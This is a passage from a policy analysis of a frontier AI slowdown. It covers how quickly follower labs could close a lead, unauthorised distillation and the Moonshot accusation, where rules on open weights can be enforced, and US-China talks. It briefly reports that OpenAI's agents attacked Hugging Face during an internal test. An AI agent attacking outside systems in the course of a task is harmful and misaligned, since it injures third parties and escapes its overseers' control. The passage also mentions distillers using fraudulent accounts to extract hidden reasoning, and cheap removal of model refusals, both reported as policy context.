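As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose that the leading closed developers are L months ahead and stop improving their models. The followers had been improving at the same speed as the leaders and now continue at a fraction r of that speed. Each month they make as much progress as they used to make in r months, so they close the gap in L/r months. The table uses L = 4 and a pause of one year.

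| Followers' speed (r) | Time to close the gap | Position when the leaders restart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 4 months | Followers 8 months ahead |
| 0.5 | 8 months | Followers 2 months ahead |
| 0.25 | 16 months | Followers 1 month behind |

The last column gives distance in months of progress at the old speed. The leaders keep their lead through the year only if r is below one third. With a seven-month lead, they could keep it as long as r was below about 0.58, so the result depends heavily on which of Epoch's two averages is used.

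Amodei wants a slowdown, which uses up the lead more gradually. If the leaders continue at a fraction s of their old speed, followers moving at r times that old speed close a lead of L months in L/(r − s) months, as long as r is larger than s. For example, if the leaders take three years to make two years' worth of progress, s is two thirds. Followers moving at the leaders' old speed would then close a four-month lead in a year, while followers at half that speed would fall further behind.

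Using a single value of r is a simplification, because the followers might slow down as they ran out of things to copy, or speed up if customers and investors left the paused companies. The relevant r is also the fastest follower's, since one company with a better model is enough to end the leaders' advantage.

### What sets the followers' speed

Distillation lets a developer skip some of the expensive work. The developer sends questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The American think tank CNAS (2026) points out that distillation is often legitimate. Companies distil their own large models into smaller ones, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to make Olmo 3. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

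The most useful estimate of the effect of unauthorised distillation, which ChinaTalk summarises, comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones. IFP estimates that this advantage alone should give the American developers a lead of about 13 months, and that unauthorised distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months. There is little evidence for the estimate of distillation's effect, and some of it comes from DeepSeek's own experiments with distilling R1.

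IFP's estimate does not give a value for r. It implies that Chinese developers without distillation would be about 13 months behind, but they might still advance as fast as the leaders from there. The estimate also does not directly cover what happens when the leaders stop. Followers could keep learning from the existing models, which would help them close the gap. Once they had caught up, they would have no stronger model to learn from, so r would probably fall just as they were about to take the lead.

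Closed developers have made distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures reduced the amount of data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. However, ChinaTalk notes that anyone using a model to write software can still see the code it writes and many of the actions it takes. Other developers can run that code to check that it works, then train on it. Coding is also the most important skill for automating AI research.

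Followers also learn by reading published research, hiring people who know which methods worked, and buying training tasks that cost the leaders far more when they were new. Open-weight releases help because another developer can study the model's design or continue training it without needing an account that someone could block. Leaders also learn from followers. mtslive acknowledges in *America First* that American companies have adopted techniques pioneered by Chinese ones.

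Computing power limits how quickly followers can use what they learn. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training and smaller updates, while limits on computing power mainly affect the large training runs behind new flagship models (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). An American rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.

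Moonshot depends heavily on such data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person familiar with its operations, who said the gap between its major releases could grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it lost all its foreign computing power. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot's r would be 0.5 or lower. Other followers might lose less, since Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether those chips can support long training runs.

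Chinese AI companies also appear to have less money than American ones. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that they spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A long American pause could narrow the gap. When Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for three weeks in 2026, many companies began experimenting with open-weight alternatives, according to an Economist article in Hindustan Times. But ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies would gain all the revenue that paused American companies lost, and any company could host an open-weight model without paying its developer much.

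### The accusation against Moonshot

In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 partly by distilling an Anthropic model. TechRadar noted that the accusation came as American companies published their letter supporting open weights. CEPA, a think tank sceptical of restrictions on China, reports the further claim that Moonshot had a "sophisticated internal platform" for using American intellectual property. Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that the White House also claimed Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

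Most of the detailed public evidence comes from the companies that say Moonshot copied them. In February Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to the Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax. ChinaTalk attributes about 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax, which leaves roughly 3 million for Moonshot and DeepSeek together. In September Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges linked to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked part of that attempt to people associated with Moonshot.

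Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture.

Both explanations could be partly right, since a company can improve its architecture and also train on Claude's answers. The account records, which outsiders cannot check, are fairly good evidence that people connected with Moonshot collected outputs from American models. They are much weaker evidence of how much those outputs improved K3, which came out months after the February exchanges. Moonshot's training records could come closer to settling the question, but outsiders cannot see them.

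People also disagree about whether distillation is wrong. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that the American companies considered it a breach of their terms of service, which is a contractual matter. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls it a widely accepted technique and objects to American claims of theft.

If the White House is right about K3, Moonshot depends more on American progress and would slow down more during an American pause. If Moonshot is right, it could probably continue at closer to its normal speed. The writer at mtslive makes a similar point about American companies, which say both that Chinese developers copy them and that China would overtake them if they slowed down. Both claims can be true only if Chinese developers could advance well without anyone to copy.

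### Do open releases make pacing futile?

The argument that a pause would be futile is that closed developers would give up money and influence, while the danger would still arrive a few months later from companies with weaker safeguards. If r = 1 and the closed developers start with a four-month lead, their followers would be eight months ahead by the end of a one-year pause. If the new leader published its weights, nobody could slow the model's spread.

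But even in that case, the pause would delay any advance beyond the current frontier by four months. The delay would be eight months at half speed and the full year at quarter speed. Amodei wants time to understand and control the most capable models, and safety researchers could use that time whoever took the lead afterwards. Four months would be much less than the year or two he hopes for.

A US rule could bind Meta, Amazon and Nvidia as well as the closed developers, so not every follower would be free to continue. The best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one on Raschka's measure, so the Chinese developers would determine how long the leaders could slow down before being overtaken. Open weights would make the problem worse by helping other companies improve on the Chinese models, but a closed Chinese model could overtake the leaders too, so a ban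 on publishing weights would not solve the problem by itself.

### Would followers slow down too?

ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down on its own without necessarily losing its lead. It discusses two policies. Limiting the computing power or the automation that American companies use for research would erase a good part of their lead, but probably not all of it. Making them hold finished models for longer before release might barely reduce the lead, because Chinese developers would have to wait for new models to learn from. If distillation and similar shortcuts save the followers six months, a six-month delay in release would set them back by about as much as they gained by catching up.

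Release delays would not slow frontier development, though the argument about them is plausible, because the companies would continue to build more capable models and use them internally. Models can cause harm before release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Delays would help outside evaluators and the public more than they would reduce the risk of losing control inside a company.

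There is some evidence that followers depend on the leaders. The Business Times' sources say that better protection against distillation was one reason Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5. But the new chip rule came into force the same month, so the two effects are hard to separate. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4, an improved version of an existing model, so losing access to the leaders' outputs seems to have slowed the company without stopping it.

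No one has seen what happens when all the leading developers slow down together. OpenAI at least partly paused its training in July after the Hugging Face attack, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic released a better model, Claude Fable 5.1, at the start of September, so followers still had something new to learn from. The writer at mtslive admits that the case for slowing down unilaterally is speculative and suggests measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American models. That measurement would be worth having before anyone relies on a low value of r.

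Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues more modestly that safety rules would reduce the American advantage in computing power, which it estimates at one to two years, by too little to matter. This is convincing for a few weeks of testing before each release, but it does not show that the United States could stop for a year without losing its lead, since the lead in models is much shorter than the lead in computing power.

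### How much time restricted access buys

A company can also let defenders use a dangerous new capability before everyone else, as Anthropic does with Mythos. In a podcast quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman gave a similar reason for pacing, saying that society may need time to "harden" against new capabilities. That time ends when someone publishes the weights of a comparable model.

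80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, expects China to match the most powerful American models after about six months. UK AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months for hacking. Defenders get less time than that, because the company must first choose trusted organisations and give them access. If this takes one month of a four-month lag, defenders have three months left to find flaws, fix them and persuade people to install the fixes. If the followers slowed to half speed as soon as the restricted model appeared, defenders would have seven months.

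Defenders may have longer than the published lag suggests, because measures such as Raschka's start only when a closed model becomes available to the public. If defenders get the model two months before its public release and an open-weight developer matches it four months after, defenders have six months. Restricting access should also make the model harder to distil, but approved users can still leak outputs, and other developers may discover the same methods themselves.

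Each new frontier model finds new flaws that defenders have to fix. If fixes take six months and open-weight models catch up after four, attackers have about two months to exploit each new set of flaws. If the leading developers paused, defenders would have a chance to catch up on existing flaws, because no stronger model would be finding new ones until the followers passed the old frontier.

In biology, preparing a defence could take far longer. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei worried that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. A four-month lag would cover only a small part of that time. Even if the followers slowed to a quarter of their speed, a comparable model would arrive after 16 months, and its developer could publish the weights before the defence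 was ready unless something prevented it.

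## Where can rules on open weights be enforced?

Governments have the most control over an open-weight model before its developer publishes it. Afterwards they can regulate the websites that store the weights, the cloud companies that run them and the organisations that use them, but they can do little about people who already have copies. They keep a fair amount of control over very large models, because few people own machines that can run them, but very little over small ones. In 2026 the US government tightened Chinese developers' access to chips and kept DeepSeek out of civilian federal systems. It announced no limit on which Chinese models private companies and individuals could download.

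| Where a rule could apply | Who has jurisdiction | What it could require | How people could evade it | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, before publication | The developer's own country; to some extent, countries where it does business | Tests, a delay or no release | Moving abroad or publishing anonymously | Later releases, or none |
| Computing power for training | Countries that make chips or have data centres | Export licences; checks on who rents chips | Smuggling, front companies, chips from elsewhere | Fewer and dearer chips, even for harmless work |
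| Download platform | Countries where the platform operates | Holding back or removing a model | Other platforms and file-sharing networks | Losing a model that their own work depends on |
| Cloud company | Countries where the company or its data centres are | Filters, customer checks or refusing a model | Foreign clouds; loading the model privately on rented machines | Higher prices and less privacy |
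| Business user or public buyer | The country where the organisation works | Testing a model before use, or avoiding it | Products that hide which model they contain | Dearer or less suitable models |
| Person who already has a copy | The country where that person lives | Not using it for crime; perhaps deleting it | Keeping quiet | Searches of private computers; legal risk for researchers |

### The developer and its chips

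For most of the leading open-weight models, only the Chinese government could stop a release. It allowed Moonshot to publish Kimi K3 on 27 July. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still let such a capable model be released with open weights. The EU can fine a foreign developer that puts a model on the EU market, but it would probably act after the weights had been uploaded.

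Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, argued against tiered restrictions at a conference in Wuzhen in November. He said people may underestimate what today's models can do, because better post-training could make the same models more capable years later (Jia, 2026, *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来*). Liu would look for solutions outside the model, such as laws and industry rules. He is right that a model could be put in the wrong tier, though a wide safety margin would make that less likely.

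American lawmakers have considered going much further. The guest article in AI Frontiers describes repeated bipartisan proposals in Congress that would have licensed only low-risk frontier models for open release and made it a crime to upload or even download an unlicensed model.

Governments can restrict chips without having to judge each model. The US Commerce Department announced a rule on 16 November to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. It requires licences to ship the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The exemption presumably leaves American cloud companies to check who rents their machines there. China's commerce ministry objected strongly and threatened countermeasures.

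Chip controls have gaps, though. The House Select Committee on China concludes in *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* that China obtains restricted chips through sophisticated smuggling networks and also buys large numbers of advanced chips legally. Chinese developers are also turning to domestic chips. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said these developers had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they can buy under approved licences.

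Even without loopholes, a chip rule would be a poorly targeted way to control open weights. It would slow the development of closed Chinese models as much as open ones, and it wouldn't restrict weights that are already public. It would also barely affect people who alter those weights, since removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train it.

### Is a ban futile once the weights are public?

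The AI reporter Tony Peng, quoted by MacCarthy, writes that published weights "are shared globally in minutes". He thinks an American ban would therefore stop only law-abiding companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the model.

MacCarthy replies that most people need a platform such as Hugging Face to get a model, or a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run it, and US law can reach all of these businesses. He argues that a ban would push the model underground, where ordinary companies and users would not look for it. He compares Peng's argument to the claim that gun control disarms only the law-abiding, and notes that governments outlaw copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material even though some people break those laws.

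Open weights are more like illegal images than guns, because both weights and images can be copied for free. Bans on such images show that a ban can make files harder to find without eliminating them. But those images have no lawful use, whereas a model that helps attackers may also help a hospital find flaws in its own software, so banning the model could also prevent lawful uses.

In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had put them on a file-sharing network. Open weights are now distributed on a much larger scale. Jia reports that Alibaba has published more than 470 Qwen models, which people have downloaded over 4 billion times. A ban on those models would leave a very large number of copies in place.

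A determined group needs only one of those copies, so Peng is probably right about such groups. MacCarthy's reply works better for people who would give up if the easiest route were closed, such as Commey's casual attackers, who have almost no substitutes for a published model. A ban could still be worthwhile if it stopped them, but a government should not expect it to stop a foreign intelligence service.

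The ban would also work better if it came early. A platform could hold a very large new model for a few weeks after the developer uploads it, so that evaluators could test it before anyone else downloads it. This would avoid the need to recall downloaded copies, but a developer in a hurry could upload the weights somewhere else, leaving American users waiting for a model that people in other countries already had.

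### Who can run a model of each size?

A model's size determines how far MacCarthy's reply holds. The memory its weights need, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Developers often use 16 bits per parameter, and users can compress the weights to about 4 bits with some loss of quality. The table shows the memory needed for a model with 30 billion parameters and for one with 2.8 trillion, the size of Kimi K3.

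| | 30 billion parameters | 2.8 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits | 60 gigabytes | 5.6 terabytes |
| Weights at 4 bits | 15 gigabytes | 1.4 terabytes |
| Time to download the 4-bit version at 100 megabits a second | 20 minutes | 31 hours |
| Nvidia H100 chips needed to hold the 4-bit version | 1 | 18 |
| Who can run it | Someone with a good gaming computer | An organisation with several servers, or anyone who can rent them |

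Peng's "minutes" is about right for the smaller model. Nvidia recently published an image model of this size, and Chinaz's *AI日报* describes it as well suited to local use because it activates only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. All the parameters still have to fit in memory, but each step takes less computation. No cloud company or platform is involved after the download, so a government would have to find the individual user.

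A model like Kimi K3 is different, because most people who want to use it have to go through a company. But the hardware needed to run it independently is a weaker barrier than it seems. Three servers with eight H100 chips each would hold the compressed weights with memory to spare, and at $3 per chip an hour they would cost $72 an hour to rent. A criminal group could afford that for a week. It could also run the model on its own machines. Muse Spark, with 816 billion parameters, runs on two high-end Apple desktops, so Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, would need about seven at the same level of compression. This would be slow and expensive, but a wealthy hobbyist could afford it.

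A cloud company also sees less than MacCarthy's argument implies. If it offers Kimi K3 as a ready-made service, it can read the requests, filter them and ban a customer. If it only rents out the machines, the customer can load encrypted weights and the company may never know which model is running. A rule could require it to check the identity of everyone who rents 24 chips or more. That would deter some misuse, but the thousands of universities and small companies that rent that many for ordinary work would face the same checks.

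Storing a large model is much easier than running it. The compressed version of Kimi K3 fits on a portable hard drive, so someone can keep a copy until suitable hardware gets cheaper. Smaller models are also improving, partly through distillation from larger ones. Rules that rely on hosts therefore restrict each new ability only until a model with that ability can run on a home computer.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

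Most of these downloads pass through one company, Hugging Face, which hosts over three million models and has 18 million developers as users. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026).

The deal has not closed. Infosecurity Magazine still described the purchase as pending in early December, and Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the US Justice Department is asking how the deal would affect competition, including whether it would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI (NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face*). The inquiry may not lead to any action. European regulators could also examine the deal.

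Nvidia would bring the money and computing power that a platform needs to screen uploads well. Testing what a new model could do after hostile fine-tuning is expensive, so a platform with three million models can test only a few of them this way. According to *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026), Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that the company could help improve safety and model evaluation on the platform. He did not promise to hold back models that tested badly.

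The ownership would make any such decision harder to trust. Removing a Chinese rival to Nvidia's Nemotron models might look self-interested even if the rival was dangerous. Leaving it up might too, since people who download models often need chips to run them. Huang thought excellent open-source models, including Chinese ones, "should be used", according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026).

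Huang promised that the platform would remain open to models from every developer and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. Critics replied that Nvidia could still make models run best on its own hardware. Huang resigned abruptly in November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. His successor will have to decide how to carry out the promises.

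Regulators could make neutrality a condition of the deal, but a strict duty to host every developer's models equally might prevent Hugging Face from removing a dangerous one. A better condition would let Hugging Face refuse a model on published safety grounds, require it to apply the same grounds to Nvidia's Nemotron models, and give developers a way to appeal to someone outside Nvidia.

A government could more easily influence a gatekeeper owned by Nvidia. Nvidia needs export licences to sell many of its chips abroad, so it would have good reason to cooperate if officials asked it to remove a model. That cooperation could speed up the response to a real emergency, but it could also let officials restrict models without a law or a public explanation. Developers might respond by moving to platforms outside American control.

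Removing a popular model could have large side effects. By August 2025, developers had shared 160,000 models derived from Qwen, according to the guest author at AI Frontiers. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) reports that Qwen had the largest model ecosystem on Hugging Face by March 2026. A rule against one Qwen model would have to specify whether it also covered the versions that hospitals, universities and small companies had built on it.

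### Organisations and individuals

A government can most easily restrict its own purchases, because it can cancel a contract without searching for hidden copies of a model. But an agency may not know which model a product uses. Cursor, a popular coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so an agency that avoided Moonshot but bought Cursor would still have been using a Chinese model. A ban on Chinese-developed models would therefore need to define how much further training makes a model American and require sellers to disclose which model they started from.

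Such bans protect the organisation that follows them. They can keep an easily hijacked model away from government email, but they do not stop a criminal from using the same model to attack that email system.

A ban on individuals possessing a model would be difficult to enforce and would endanger useful research, since people who test safeguards need copies too. It makes more sense to punish harmful use instead, as existing computer crime laws do. Other companies can also hinder misuse. The guest author at AI Frontiers mentions banks that block suspicious payments, security companies that fix software flaws, and suppliers of fertiliser or synthetic DNA that control who buys from them.

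These measures work no matter which model a person used, including a stolen or altered one. They may be the most dependable option in biology, where an attacker still needs materials. They help less against hacking, because an attacker may need nothing beyond a computer and an internet connection.

### What Washington considered and what it decided

Officials have discussed several ways to restrict Chinese open-weight models, most of which Axios described in August. The table gives the outcomes announced by early December 2026.

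| Measure | Whom it would affect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for breaches | Platforms and cloud companies | Considered in 2025; not announced |
| Adding developers to the Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign companies | Chinese developers | Weighed; no decision announced |
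| Restrictions based on supply-chain security | American companies using the models | Weighed; no decision announced |
| Official advice against using Chinese models | American users | Considered; not announced |
| Excluding DeepSeek from civilian federal systems | Federal agencies | In force; made public in October |
| Licences for advanced chips going to five countries | Chinese developers renting chips abroad | In force since 19 November |

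The hosting order would probably have worked as a ban. No company can guarantee that a model contains no hidden flaw, so a careful host facing unlimited liability would refuse to host it. A narrower duty to test a model, fix known problems and report breaches would let hosts keep offering models while giving them a reason to be careful.

The Entity List is poorly suited to stopping Americans from downloading open-weight models, which would take a different rule. A listing mainly controls what others may export to the named company, although Axios described it as effectively cutting off American access without a licence. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in January 2025, and government testers could still download its GLM-5.2 model from Hugging Face in 2026. A listing can, however, make it harder for a developer to buy chips for its next model.

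The measures that took effect apply to federal agencies and chip suppliers, which officials can identify and inspect. Diplomacy has also limited what the administration is willing to do. Trump put off tougher chip limits before meeting Xi Jinping in November, according to American reports cited by HeadTopics. He told reporters he did not want to insult China just before arriving.

### The House committees' report

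Congress has pushed for more. In April 2026 the House committees on homeland security and on China began investigating how American companies use Chinese models. They published their findings on 20 November.

The committees first sent letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes Cursor (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026). They added the delivery company DoorDash in July and acknowledged in their letter to it that companies may choose Chinese open-weight models for their abilities, lower costs and "greater customization" (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

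Uren (2026) reports in Lawfare, a law and security site, that the committees gathered written answers, documents and briefings from the three companies. They also used data from OpenRouter, where 60% of the tokens Americans requested in August went to open-weight models, mostly Chinese ones. The committees think such figures could greatly understate total use, because OpenRouter has no data on models that companies run on their own machines. American models accessed through an online service could cost up to 30 times as much per token, but the committees did not calculate what it costs a company to run an open-weight model itself.

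The companies' answers to the committees are more informative than the traffic figures. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's models in customer support, said closed models gave it less flexibility. DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models. It treats their output as untrusted and checks the model files against digital fingerprints to make sure nobody has changed them. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. Cursor may also have commercial reasons to switch, because SpaceX, which bought it in August, develops its own Grok models.

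Neither the three companies nor OpenRouter's users are representative of the whole economy. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026) reports that Chinese developers' models generated 73% of OpenRouter's tokens in the latest week counted as of 3 December, but American apps had 81% of the download market in the third quarter. A ban on Chinese models would therefore affect software developers much more than people who use a chatbot on their phone.

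Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the two chairmen's 12 recommendations would prohibit Chinese-developed models in federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop organisations from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. They would also expand existing restrictions beyond DeepSeek. The recommendations would not stop a private company outside those areas from using Qwen.

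The committees also want the government to help build American alternatives. A national programme would offer developers public computing power, shared evaluation facilities, and lawful access to American frontier models for training. Federal purchases would provide reliable demand. Uren considers this the best idea in the report, because restricting Chinese developers has not worked as well as Washington hoped. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby against the access for training, which could amount to letting American competitors legally distil their models.

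Uren finds the evidence of security risk "a bit handwavy". The committees warned that ordinary tests might miss problems in Chinese models. He points out that this could be true of any AI system, and that the companies the committees questioned were already taking precautions. He is more worried about American companies becoming dependent on Chinese technology.

His criticism seems fair, and the committees could have made a more specific case. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 was far easier to hijack than American models, while GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack. A rule based on origin treats the two models alike, but a rule based on test results would exclude R1-0528 and might allow GLM-5.2. Origin still matters if the concern is deliberate sabotage that tests cannot find, or future dependence on China. Those are much stronger reasons to keep Chinese models out of military systems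 or power stations than out of a restaurant app.

### Rules that cross borders

MacCarthy's plan to require safety tests for access to the American market could matter to a company like Moonshot, which earns money from its own service and from deals with large hosts. A research group that gives its weights away and sells nothing would lose very little. Many of the costs would fall on American companies that could no longer use a cheap model, which might weaken political support for the rule.

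A developer that wants to sell in several countries would prefer not to repeat the same tests in each. At the Wuzhen conference, John Higgins, who heads an international AI governance association, called for common evaluations and certification across borders, according to Guangming Online's *人工智能乌镇对话* (2026). Under mutual recognition, one country would accept another's test results if the evaluators met agreed standards. Countries could start with a small set of tests for hacking and biology. Trying to agree on political content would probably end the effort, since Chinese and American regulators want different answers.

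For open weights, a certificate could include the same kind of digital fingerprint that DoorDash uses. Anyone could then check that a downloaded file was exactly the one evaluators had tested. But changing even one parameter changes the fingerprint, so a hospital that fine-tuned a certified model would have an uncertified one. Regulators could approve small changes after a quick retest, which would cost money, or certify only the original and leave users responsible for their own changes.

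MacCarthy thinks the most serious enforcement problem is companies and data centres beyond the reach of American law, and that only cooperation with China can solve it. He notes that the United States and China already work together against child sexual abuse networks and online scam centres. The two countries held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the AI dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

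Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Sharing these practices would not oblige either country to use them, but his statement is the closest any official statement comes to addressing open weights, because only a test before release can still prevent publication.

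Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Bessent later said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. On the same day, Trump told other leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

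The two governments had scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither had published an account of it by early December, so the public does not know whether the meeting took place or what they discussed. None of the public accounts of the earlier meetings mentions open weights.

Three days before the scheduled round, Abiri (2026) proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that China and the United States next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. A narrow agreement could have each government require its own developers to run the same worst-case fine-tuning test before publishing a frontier model, and to delay publication if the result exceeded an agreed threshold. Neither country would have to inspect the other's laboratories at first, because each could repeat the test once the weights were public. But a model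 that failed would stay private, so the other country would have to take its existence and test result on trust.
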